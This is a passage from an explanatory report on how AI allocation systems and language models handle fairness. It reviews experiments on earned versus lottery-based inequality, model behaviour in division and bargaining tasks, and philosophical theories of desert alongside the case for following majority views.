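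A good test could borrow from the public goods experiment by Chaudhuri and colleagues, in which everyone did the same three-minute coding task before learning how it might matter. In half the groups, the best performer would become the head, and in the other half, a random draw would decide. The test would then have three steps:

1. Have both kinds of group vote between the existing AI rule and the libertarian rule.
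2. Train one new rule on data from the earned groups and another on data from the random groups, using a model of votes that can take fairness into account.
3. Have new groups of both kinds vote between the two new rules.

If the origin of inequality affects how people vote, the rule trained on earned endowments should win a larger share of the vote in earned groups than in random ones. If people vote nearly entirely out of self-interest, the rule's share should be about the same in both. Spectators could also judge the payouts, which would show whether the players had no view about the origin or had one but still voted for the rule that paid them more.

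People who do well on a coding task may play the game differently than others, so a change in votes might come from who the heads are rather than how they got the position. Because everyone does the task, researchers could address this confound by comparing heads who earned the position with randomly chosen heads who happened to have the best scores.

### Rules that record only the starting amount

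A system can also ignore the origin because its designers never included it in the problem. Computer scientists who study fair allocation usually ask how to divide a set of items fairly without considering what people already have. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, give each person *i* a starting level of well-being, *b*ᵢ, and aim to make the final outcomes equal. If person *i* gets a bundle *X*ᵢ and values it at *u*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ), their basic condition is that for every other person *j* who gets anything,

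*b*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) ≥ *b*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ(*X*ⱼ)

Nobody should envy another person's starting level and bundle taken together. This is often impossible when items can't be divided, so researchers usually allow envy that would disappear if the other person gave up one item. A division that meets this weaker standard always exists when starting levels are left out, but may not exist when they are included.

Boehmer and Kreisel give an example with four identical items. One person starts at 1 and values each item at 3, and the other starts at 10 and values each at 10. Every division of the items leaves one person with too much reason to envy the other. In general, even finding out whether an acceptable division exists is computationally hard.

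Boehmer and Kreisel therefore propose a weaker condition that can always be met, and a simple procedure for meeting it. The people with the lowest starting level choose items first, and others join in once everyone already choosing has caught up with them. Suppose two people start at 2 and 8, and each of ten items is worth 1 to both. The first person takes six items, then the two take turns, and both finish at 10.

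The procedure gives this answer no matter why the second person is ahead. An egalitarian would accept that, but a meritocrat would object if the second person had earned the extra 6. Boehmer and Kreisel cite two 2025 studies as the only earlier work on generally unequal starting positions. Those studies begin with some items already allocated, and they don't distinguish earned from unearned holdings either.

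Ignoring the origin makes sense for some of the uses Boehmer and Kreisel have in mind. One is an Indian health programme that can make only a limited number of calls to new mothers each week and gives priority to those who engage with it least. Few people would say that the more engaged mothers had earned a right to the calls. For money or jobs, a meritocratic version could count only the unearned part of each person's starting level, but someone would first have to work out how large that part was.

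## Do language models apply a stable standard of fairness?

The language models that researchers have tested do not share one standard of fairness, and most of the older ones changed their answers when only the layout of the question changed. Some newer models look steadier. In one test of 14 models, they consistently gave more money to people whose need had an outside cause than to people who had caused it themselves. But no published experiment appears to have asked a language model to divide the same sum after a lottery and after a contest decided by performance, which is how researchers measure the effect of the origin of inequality in people.

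Unlike the AI that won votes in the online game, language models were not trained specifically to divide resources. Any standard of fairness they apply comes from the text they learned from and from human ratings of their answers on many subjects.

### Four standards in one small problem

Most of the tests use items that people value differently, because the usual standards of fairness then give different answers. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example in which one person values items A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. Whoever divides the items may leave one unallocated.

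| Division | First person has | Second person has | Standard it meets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to the first, B to the second | 45 | 40 | Free of envy |
| C to the first, A to the second | 35 | 35 | Equal |
| A to the first, B and C to the second | 45 | 65 | Best for the worst-off |
| A and C to the first, B to the second | 80 | 40 | Highest total |

A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's items. The equal division is not envy-free, because the first person holds C but prefers A. It also leaves both people worse off than the envy-free division. The last two divisions are efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing.

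When two workers share 6 dollars, a 3–3 split meets the first three standards at once, and every split has the same total. A model's answers about items are therefore weak evidence of how it would divide a lottery prize. The item problems also include no reason why one person might deserve more than another.

### What the models of 2024 did by default

Hosseini and Khanna took ten such problems from a questionnaire study by the economists Herreiner and Puppe (2007) and asked four models for the fairest division, 100 times per problem. The table shows the percentage of answers that met each standard, and one answer can meet several.

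| | Equal, or as near as possible | Free of envy | Best for the worst-off | Highest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 |

People proposed equal divisions about four times as often as the models did. People proposed envy-free divisions even more often than equal ones, but partly because there were more of them to find. One problem had 28 envy-free divisions and only one equal division.

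The contrast between people and models is clearest in a problem where only one division made everyone equally well off. That division was the most common human answer, at 32.6 percent. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 tries, and the other models never did.

Another problem added 5 units of money. Three people valued three items as follows:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
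| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If the first person gets item 1, the second gets item 2 and the third gets item 3, they have 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. Among people, 55.1 percent gave this answer. GPT-4o gave it in 8 percent of its responses and Gemini in 2 percent. Claude and Llama never gave it.

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a much larger set of randomly generated problems, typically with five people and fifteen items. They used the weaker envy standard from the previous section, which allows envy that would disappear if the other person gave up one item. A score of 100 percent meets the standard. A score of 35 percent means somebody values their own items at only 35 percent of another person's,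 even after setting aside that person's best item.

| | Total value, as a share of the highest possible | Score on envy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Standard algorithm | 86% | 100% |

The algorithm in the last row maximises the product of people's values instead of their sum. Its results show that the models, which were asked to divide the items "fairly", could have met the envy standard by giving up an average of 6 to 8 points of total value.

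The models' scores on envy fell further when some people assigned higher values to everything, while the total stayed high. The models seem to have given more to whoever reported larger values. They did better on about 4,800 real problems from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods, where everyone's values add up to the same number.

These models all date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Cookson and colleagues also told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning, so some of the envy may come from the difficulty of the task rather than a preference for high totals.

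### Choosing a division instead of constructing one

The difficulty of constructing a division explains much of GPT-4o's behaviour. Hosseini and Khanna repeated five problems but let the models choose from a menu of four or five divisions, mostly the ones people had proposed most often. In one problem, GPT-4o had constructed the equal division only once in 100 tries, but it chose that division from the menu more than 80 percent of the time. So did Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had never constructed it.

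The explanations the models gave with their original answers suggest why. The models often handed out items one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which tends to produce a high total and sometimes an envy-free division, but rarely an equal one. They also made mistakes when comparing values. Finding an equal division usually takes some searching, but recognising one in a list only requires comparing a few numbers.

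The menu did not have this effect on the other two models: Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the equal division less than 2 percent of the time and Llama 3 less than 1 percent. On another menu, where all five divisions were unequal, Gemini picked the most unequal one in 93 of 100 answers and Llama in 73. GPT-4o picked the least unequal one in 89 and Claude in 73. These models do seem to have had different standards, which the original task had hidden.

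The change in GPT-4o's answers isn't really comparable with the effect of the extra menu option on American spectators, described earlier. The spectators only had to type an amount, so both versions of their task were about equally easy.

### Layout, order and format

The models from 2024 also responded to changes that left the problem and its difficulty almost the same. Hosseini and Khanna normally let a model answer freely and then asked it to restate its answer in a fixed format. When they asked for the fixed format from the start, the most common answer changed in 3 of the 10 problems for GPT-4o, 5 for Llama, 6 for Gemini and 7 for Claude.

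In one problem with the fixed format, Gemini gave the same division in 99 of 100 answers. This division was free of envy, was best for the worst-off and had the highest total. When Hosseini and Khanna listed the same items in a different order, Gemini gave that division in only 7. The first version alone could have made Gemini's standard of fairness look very firm. Repeating one prompt many times measures how random a model's answers are, but not whether they would change with a different prompt.

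When Cookson and colleagues listed everyone's values by item instead of by person, the total value of Claude's and Gemini's allocations rose slightly, perhaps because it was easier to see who valued each item most. The paper is inconsistent about the effect on envy. According to its introduction, Claude and Gemini became slightly fairer with the new list, but according to its results section, they became less fair. The models divided heirlooms among siblings much as they divided machines among teams or objects among people, at least when the setting was described in a single line.

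### Telling a model what to aim for

A developer can try to replace a model's default standard by naming another in the prompt, but this worked much better for total value than for equality. When Hosseini and Khanna told the models that they cared about equality, GPT-4o chose the equal division about 17 percent of the time, averaged over four problems, and the others did so less than 4 percent of the time. When the models were told that they cared about total value, Claude maximised it in at least 99 percent of its answers to every problem, and GPT-4o did so in 51 to 96 percent, depending on the problem. When the prompt asked for the "most desirable" division, or just for "an allocation", the division with the highest total became the most common result for all four models.

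Cookson and colleagues found that a formula could keep models to a fairness standard better than the word "fair". They compared three prompts: one that asked for a fair division, one that defined the weaker envy standard and called it a fairness criterion, and one that set the same condition as a mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness or people receiving goods. The second prompt reduced envy, but the models still drifted towards high totals when people's values differed more. With the third, GPT-4o and Gemini kept to the condition much more steadily, but Claude still drifted.

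Cookson and colleagues suggest that the word "fairness" leads a model to mix the stated criterion with other notions of fairness. If that is right, a developer who wants a model to take the origin of an inequality into account might do better to give it a formula, such as payment in proportion to tasks completed, than to tell it to reward people fairly for what they earned. Nobody seems to have tried this.

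### Newer models judge their own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.6-Terra in a different role. Each model played one of four pirates who had divided ten items, and judged its own share. The models were given the same sequences of ten questions as 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada. Some questions asked whether the share was acceptable. Others asked whether the pirate would keep it or swap with someone else, and keeping it counted as accepting. The table shows the percentage of shares accepted for each type of question.

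| | "Acceptable?" | "Keep or swap?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 73 | 31 |
| Phi-4-14B | 63 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30 | 26 |

GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much steadier and much stricter than people. They accepted nearly every envy-free share and hardly anything that met only a weaker standard. If envy-freeness is the standard, both questions have the same answer, because a pirate who envies nobody has no reason to swap.

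Han and colleagues point out that the two questions pose different decisions. Someone can find a share perfectly acceptable and still take a better one when offered, so the human drop from 73 to 31 should not be read as mere confusion. A smaller change in wording, replacing "acceptable" with "fair", also lowered acceptance across the models, though less for the advanced ones.

The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4-14B also changed with the question. Han and colleagues had another model label the criterion behind each answer. When a pirate saw only its own items, the usual criterion was whether they were worth at least a quarter of the treasure. When the question was about swapping, the criterion was mostly the model's own gain, unless the division was already envy-free.

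The newer models' consistency did not make them better stand-ins for people. GPT-5.6-Terra matched the answer of the person it was paired with 61 percent of the time, while the much smaller Phi-4-14B did so 67 percent of the time. When a mutually beneficial swap was available, all the models took it more than 80 percent of the time, while people took it less than half the time. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, whereas a substantial share of people did.

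Han and colleagues then trained two of the smaller models on the human answers. Phi-4-14B improved on the "acceptable" questions, mainly by repeating the most common human answer whether or not the share was fair. A model that does this can score well on agreement with people without having learned what their answers depend on. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40 percent. The data set was small, so these results don't show that such training must fail.

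The models playing pirates were strict, which seems to conflict with the earlier models' tolerance of envy for the sake of a high total. The pirate models are newer, but they were also judging what they received, while the earlier models were dividing things for others. No study has run the same models in both roles on the same problems, so either change could explain the difference.

### Stakes and opponents in bargaining games

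In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the other player rejects it, both get nothing. A stingy offer is therefore risky, and people usually offer more than they give in the dictator game described earlier.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models in both games with stakes from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees. It used the instructions from an earlier experiment in Indian villages, where people offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the same steady decline. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, generally offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. The other five, including GPT-4o and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the reverse. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in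 the dictator game.

Two changes to the prompt shifted most models' offers. Adding a sentence that asked for human-like decisions raised the offers of all models except GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though many already offered more than people had. Mentioning that the model already had 493 rupees lowered nearly every model's offers, substantially for GPT-4o and three others, whereas starting wealth had not significantly changed people's offers. The villagers had earned their starting wealth in a task before the game. Polachek and colleagues varied whether the models had starting wealth, but not how they had got it.

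In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had language models play the ultimatum game against different opponents, with stakes from 10 to 10,000 dollars. Average offers ranged from 7.5 percent of the money for GPT-5 mini to 68 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. People offer slightly more than 40 percent. Each tenfold rise in the stakes lowered the Llama model's offer by about 13 percentage points, raised Gemma 3's by about 6 and left GPT-5 mini's unchanged. When the opponent was a human instead of an AI, a small DeepSeek model offered 27 points more and Gemma 3 offered 24 points less.

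Offers changed most with whose money was being divided. With 10 dollars at stake and an AI opponent, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 percent when it played for itself, but about 20 percent when it advised a human player. A model has no use for dollars, so its generosity with its own imaginary money may be a poor guide to how it would treat other people's money.

A consistent player might respond to both the stakes and the opponent, since both are features of the game. Offers in the ultimatum game also reflect both fairness and caution. In another version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that offers above half reflect the risk of rejection, so they look less like altruism and more like a poor estimate of what the other player would accept.

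Other studies varied who was playing or how the game was presented. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, gave Gemma-7B male and female identities, and its average offers in the ultimatum game stayed between 46 and 48 percent. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) used a dictator game with eight versions each of the general instructions, the amount and the unit. None of these studies varied whether the player had earned the money, won it or been given it.

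### Why someone needs the money

The closest published test, *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), varies the cause of people's need. Lukk asked 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to evaluate requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote the requests by hand, using real appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe as a guide. One rent appeal had five versions. In three of them, the writer lost a job after months of weak sales, quit in the hope of finding something better, or lost the job by missing shifts because of drinking. Another added treatment and 30 days of sobriety to the drinking story, and the last gave no cause.

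The models divided 10,000 dollars among several requests at a time. On average, people whose need had an outside cause got 469 dollars more than people who had caused it by an ordinary choice. People who had made an ordinary choice got 691 dollars more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. A stated effort to recover added 795 dollars. With five causes in a set, an equal share would be 2,000 dollars, so the 469-dollar difference is nearly a quarter of an equal share.

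Lukk also varied the format, asking the models to rate requests one at a time, rank them side by side, or divide the money. Some sets contained requests identical except for one feature, which made the comparison obvious. Others also varied the story to disguise the comparison. The cause had consistent effects across formats and models, though their size differed. The combined standardised effect was 1.33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

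The effects of race and gender, which Lukk signalled through names, were small and depended on the format. The models slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants when rating them individually, but placed Asian applicants slightly below white ones when ranking them. When only the names differed, the typical model split the money equally every time. In the disguised sets, the average gap by race rose from $36 to $121.

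The equal splits suggest that the models, or their training, treated a comparison by name, but not one by cause, as a test of bias. When the causes differed, the typical model split the money equally only 3 percent of the time, even in the obvious sets. Changing the cause changed the split in every format, as it should if the cause itself matters, while the effect of changing the name depended heavily on how the request was presented.

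This is good evidence that current models respond to whether people are responsible for their hardship. It is weaker evidence about earned inequality, because a person could want to help someone who lost a job through no fault of their own and still let a lottery winner keep the prize. One author wrote all the requests, and they differed in tone as well as cause, since a story about drinking carries blame that a story about weak sales does not. Lukk had no human answers to the same requests, and compared the models with general patterns from surveys about who deserves help.

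### A test that separates origin from wording

The missing test would make language models spectators in the case of the two workers and the 6 dollars, so researchers would not have to decide what it means for a model to have its own money. They would vary both the origin of the inequality (lottery or performance) and the wording (with or without the extra option "I do not want to redistribute"), which gives four conditions. The Gini coefficients below are invented to show what different models might produce.

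| The model responds to | Lottery | Lottery, extra option | Performance | Performance, extra option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin only | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Wording only | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing only the first cell with the last would show the same change in the first two models, although one responds to the origin and the other to the menu. With all four cells, researchers can estimate the origin effect as the average difference between performance and lottery under the same wording, and the wording effect as the average difference between wordings for the same origin. The human evidence on the extra option comes only from lotteries, so they would need data from new human spectators for the last cell, and preferably for all four.

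Tests should also vary the order of the workers, the order of the options and the answer format, because these mattered so much to the models of 2024. They should vary any opinion the user expresses as well. In one conversation published by Conlon and Schwardmann, a chatbot described a participant's preference for rewarding the contest winner as "a clear and internally consistent stance", but it might have said the same of a preference for an equal split.

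Some further precautions would make the results easier to interpret:

- **Mention both a lottery and a contest in every prompt.** One would decide who got the 6 dollars and the other something trivial, such as who got a blue badge, without saying which worker that was. A model that merely reacts to the word "lottery" would then give the same answer in both versions.
- **Show one case per conversation.** Lukk's results suggest that models may behave differently when a side-by-side comparison makes the purpose obvious. Most human spectators also saw only one version.
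- **Use many paraphrases.** If a model's answers varied as much as people's, about 150 per cell would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a menu effect as large as the human one. But 150 answers to a single prompt could all share one quirk of that prompt, as Gemini's 99 identical answers did.
- **Compare the spread of answers as well as the average.** Most Americans either equalised a lottery prize or left it alone. A model that always moved 2 dollars would have nearly the same average Gini and represent almost none of them.

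A test could also vary how much luck matters. Preuss and colleagues describe a fairness ideal as a rule that turns the initial earnings and a number *z* into a final division, where *z* is 0 if performance decided the earnings and 1 if chance did. Asking a model about several values of *z* would show whether it redistributes more as luck matters more, or only switches between two stock answers. Its answers could be compared with existing data on human choices at known odds.

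Assigned money needs a separate test, using the "high" role from the first section. A coin toss could fill the role in half the cases and a rule such as seniority in the other half. If a model equalised lottery prizes but didn't redistribute money from a role filled by coin toss, its answers would depend on whether the prompt described chance as awarding a prize or a position.

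## Should an allocation system follow the majority's view of what was earned?

The majority has a better claim to decide what should count as earned than to decide who earned what. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about what people deserve, so a designer has no settled theory to substitute for people's own views. But whether a lottery or better work produced a particular gap is a matter of fact, and a majority can be wrong about it. A majority that has the facts right can still vote to exploit a minority, so there is also a case for limiting what it can decide.

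### Five philosophers and 6 dollars

The five theories lead to different answers when one of the two workers gets all 6 dollars through better work, a lottery or random assignment to a "high" role.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to what they have if they acquired it justly or were given it by an owner who chose to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* calls this a historical entitlement doctrine. If the organiser owned the 6 dollars and paid them out on terms both workers accepted, the winner may keep them, whatever the reason for winning. If the organiser promised to pay by the task and then drew lots, the winner may not be entitled to the money. The origin of a gap therefore matters a great deal to Nozick, but he looks for theft, fraud and broken agreements, while a meritocrat looks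 at performance. In the actual experiments, the organiser still owned the money and had let a spectator decide how to divide it, so Nozick's theory would permit any split.

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1971) asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, talents or luck. He calls this the original position, and describes the choosers as standing behind a veil of ignorance. He argues that they would demand equal basic rights, and would accept unequal wealth only if it also benefited the people with the least. He calls the rule about wealth the difference principle.

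Rawls (1999) writes that nobody deserves their natural talents or their starting place in society. He doubts that people deserve credit for effort either, because the character that makes them try hard depends largely on family and early circumstances. People are still entitled to whatever a fair system has promised them for doing certain things. But that entitlement comes from the rules, so it can't settle what the rules should be.

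Rawls meant these principles for a society's basic institutions, but a small example shows how they work. Suppose that under equal pay the two workers produce 6 dollars in total and get 3 each. A bonus for the better worker would encourage both and raise the total to 10, split 6–4. Giving the better worker everything would raise it to 12, split 12–0. Under the difference principle, the bonus is the best arrangement because the worse-off worker gets 4 dollars instead of 3 or 0. This would be true even if the better worker did better only because of quicker eyes. The principle would not justify a lottery prize that raised nobody's output.

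Ronald Dworkin and G. A. Cohen tried to separate what people choose from what happens to them, an approach philosophers usually call luck egalitarianism. According to *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), its aim is to remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. Dworkin distinguished option luck, which follows from a gamble someone chose to take, from brute luck, which doesn't. A lottery that neither worker chose to enter is brute luck, so the winner should share the prize. If both had turned down a sure 3 dollars for a chance of 6, the result would stand.

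Dworkin wanted the distribution of resources to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", in the words quoted by *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000). A worker may therefore end up with more for working longer hours, but not for having quicker eyes. To decide how much to compensate people for unequal talents, Dworkin asked what insurance they would have bought if everyone had faced the same risk of lacking those talents. Suppose two workers each had an even chance of being the one with quick eyes, and both would have agreed in advance that whoever got them should pay the other 2 dollars. A 2-dollar tax now carries out that agreement, and the split becomes 4–2. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022), a set of course notes from Pomona College, objects that people who never bought the policy never made a choice, and that the average policy might not cover what a disabled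 person needs.

Cohen drew the line between choice and luck differently from Dworkin. As Anderson (1999) explains in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Dworkin expects people to pay for their own expensive tastes, while Cohen would compensate them for tastes they didn't choose, for example if they can't help being bored by cheap hobbies. By the same reasoning, Cohen might compensate a worker who did less because they couldn't help finding the task unbearable. Dworkin would probably treat that as a difference in ambition.

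Elizabeth Anderson thinks luck egalitarianism is a mistake. She argues that, on its strictest version, an uninsured driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn has no claim of justice to medical care. By the same reasoning, firefighters, people who live near a geological fault and parents who give up paid work to look after children would have no claim to help when things go wrong, because they chose the risk. Victims of brute luck do get help, but for a reason Anderson considers insulting. She imagines a "State Equality Board" sending untalented people a letter with their cheques, regretting that nobody values what little they have to offer.

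Anderson's alternative, democratic equality, guarantees every law-abiding citizen the social conditions of freedom, even after imprudent choices. Citizens are responsible for the rest. On this view, the 6-dollar gap, whatever its origin, is unjust only if it leaves one worker destitute or under the other's control.

| | Longer hours | Quicker eyes | Lottery | "High" role, filled at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
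| Nozick, once the winner owns the money | 6–0 | 6–0 | 6–0 | 6–0 |
| Rawls | Whatever rule gives the worse-off worker most | Same | Same | Same |
| Dworkin | More to the harder worker | Reduced as far as insurance would | 3–3 | 3–3 |
| Cohen | More to the harder worker, if working harder was a real choice | 3–3 | 3–3 | 3–3 |
| Anderson | No objection to the gap itself | Same | Same | Same |
| Most Americans and Norwegians | More to the better worker | More to the better worker | 3–3 | Probably 3–3 |

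Christiano (1999) argues that luck egalitarians need not accept Anderson's description of their view. They could also say that nobody deserves to die for a bad turn. Anderson broadly agrees, but replies that this means guaranteeing particular goods, such as medical care, instead of compensating people for bad luck in general. The letter is most damaging to a system that has to judge each person's talents, and less so to a tax on high incomes, which doesn't require judging anyone.

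### Talent, and other places where people disagree with the philosophers

Most Americans and Norwegians agree with Dworkin and Cohen about lotteries, but they are closer to Nozick on talent, which they see as a fairer basis for income than luck. None of the five theories combines these two judgments.

Treating talent differently from lottery luck may be a confusion, but there is a possible defence. People seem to care whether someone has acted on a talent, and a lottery winner has done nothing comparable. Rawls could answer that acting on a talent takes character, which depends on upbringing. But that argument counts equally against rewarding hard work, which most people are unwilling to give up. Dworkin avoids that conclusion by treating people's ambitions as their own. Knight, in *Distributive Luck*, says that Dworkin's theory aims to be continuous with ordinary ethics. The theory largely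 matches ordinary views about effort but not about talent, and it is hard to show that ordinary people are the ones who are mistaken.

Many people would give something to a person who took a risk and lost, which is more lenient than Dworkin's position on gamblers. Many also reward only the tasks a worker completed, even when they know that equal pay would have closed the gap in completed work. This treats discouraged workers more harshly than Cohen would.

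### Reasons to follow the majority

These disagreements are a reason to follow the majority. A developer who built Rawls's view of talent into a system would overrule most of the people it serves, on a question that philosophers haven't settled either. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues argue in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) that developers should not simply encode their own moral beliefs, and that no moral theory is guaranteed wide support among people with different beliefs.

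Voting can also make a decision easier to accept. Fehr and Wu use the term "procedural legitimacy" for people's willingness to accept even an unfavourable outcome because the procedure seemed fair. Someone who loses 3 dollars has more reason to accept the loss if it comes from a rule they had a vote on than if it comes from a company's private theory of justice.

The argument from legitimacy is stronger for real votes than for predicted ones. A system trained on paid raters' judgments follows those judgments, and the people who live under its decisions may never have been asked. Neuman (2026) writes in *Justice After Identity* that such a system "is aligned with that procedure, not necessarily with justice", and adds that a government can't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say. The AI that won votes in the online game had a stronger claim to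 legitimacy because real players tried its rule and voted on it, but its training rewarded simulated votes.

### Reasons not to

A majority can use its votes against people it dislikes. Neuman points out that strong public support for a discriminatory policy would not make it just. In *What do people value in equality?*, a review of research on support for redistribution, Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues (2025) conclude that rich ethnic majorities restrict redistribution to avoid benefiting poor ethnic minorities. A system trained on such votes could learn to treat a minority's poverty as deserved, when the voters objected to the minority itself.

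It is also unclear which majority a system should follow. Most Norwegians would split a lottery prize equally, but most Chinese people apparently would not. A company that operates in both countries could use a different rule in each. But if a Norwegian and a Chinese worker had to share a prize, most people in one of the countries would object to whichever rule the company applied.

Another problem is that a system can change the opinions it follows. Fehr and Wu argue that institutions both respond to people's ideas of fairness and shape them. Contracts, for example, affect what the parties feel entitled to, even when the material incentives stay the same. If a system pays lottery winners in full for ten years, people may come to expect it, and later votes would seem to confirm that the system was right.

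### Mistakes of fact

A disagreement with the majority can be about principle or about what happened, and evidence can correct only mistakes about what happened. For example, if the 100 spectators in the first section falsely believed that a lottery winner had done better work, correcting that belief would turn a 70 to 30 majority for 4–2 into an equally large majority for 3–3, because the meritocrats would switch sides.

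Majorities can judge facts very accurately if people make independent mistakes. If 101 voters each have a 60 percent chance of identifying the better worker, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if shared misleading evidence lowers each voter's chance to 40 percent, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. Beliefs about real inequality seem closer to the second case. Grimalda and colleagues report that Americans are too optimistic about people's chances of rising from a low income to a high one, while Europeans seem too pessimistic. Americans may therefore treat too much inequality as earned, and Europeans too little.

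Correcting such beliefs usually has little effect on how much redistribution people want. In the experiments that Grimalda and colleagues review, people who received accurate information about inequality, social mobility or their own position updated their beliefs, but their support for redistribution changed little or not at all. This seems to conflict with the spectator experiments, where the origin of a gap strongly affected how much spectators redistributed. One explanation is that much of the information described the size of the inequality or people's own position, and only some of it described the causes. Spectators also knew exactly what would happen to the money they moved, while a voter who learns that mobility is low may still doubt that a tax would help.

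A designer could separate people's beliefs about what caused a gap from their principles for dividing money by asking what they think caused it, and then how they would divide the money if the cause had been a lottery or better work. The system could learn from the answers about division and get its facts about causes elsewhere. Grimalda and colleagues report that 38.7 percent of respondents are "opportunity meritocrats", who want to equalise opportunities but not outcomes, 35.2 percent are libertarians and 25.6 percent are egalitarians. No group has a majority, so close votes would often depend on what the meritocrats believe about people's opportunities.

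The line between the two kinds of disagreement isn't always clear. Two people can agree that a low-paid worker did 5 tasks and would have done 17 at the higher rate, and still disagree about what the worker earned. A designer who called one of them mistaken would be imposing a principle while claiming to correct an error. A reasonable way to tell the two kinds apart is to check whether people still disagree once they accept the same description of what happened.

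### Choosing a rule without knowing your place

Rawls's veil of ignorance may offer another way to improve on a simple vote. Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind tested it in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees for money in a group with three bots, which participants in most of the studies thought were people. Each member received a random field, ranging from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant would add to some members' harvests.

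Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant. Under "Collect as many trees as possible", it helped the players with the densest fields. Under the other, it helped "the players who are most disadvantaged at the start of the round". Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others learned it afterwards.

The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. If half of the people who knew their field chose that principle, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean about 72 percent chose it behind the veil.

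| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with avatars | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Labels read "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

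Weidinger and colleagues interpret the last result as a sign that the veil has its effect only when a principle is described to people in words. They may be right, but a null result in a study of 235 people is weak evidence. If the description does matter, so does its wording, because "most disadvantaged" evokes more sympathy than "as many trees as possible".

The veil also seemed to make choices more stable. After the harvest, participants got a new field and said which principle they would choose in a hypothetical extra round. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, and had benefited from it, now had a good field and so a reason to switch. In this group, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. The veil may not have changed anyone's convictions, since people who knew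 they had a poor field could have chosen the principle out of self-interest and dropped it when their interests changed.

The reasons for people's choices are less certain. In study 1, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, by a common statistical measure, while attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. But participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally describe that as fair. Concern for the other players can't easily explain why the veil raised support for helping the disadvantaged in study 4, where the others in the group were bots with no use for money.

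For earned inequality, the main limitation is that a random draw assigned the fields, so a meritocrat had no reason to object to helping the people with poor ones. Neither principle referred to why anyone was disadvantaged. The same people might have chosen differently if the best players had won the best fields. The Brown University students, for instance, chose lower taxes for quiz incomes even before they knew their rank, though Rawls's veil would also have hidden how good they were at quizzes.

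### Five designs and their costs

A designer who doesn't want to copy the majority's verdict on each case has several alternatives, which can also be combined.

| Design | What it offers | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rule that depends on a recorded origin | Can treat lotteries and performance differently, as most people do | Someone has to establish the origin, and people have a reason to falsify it |
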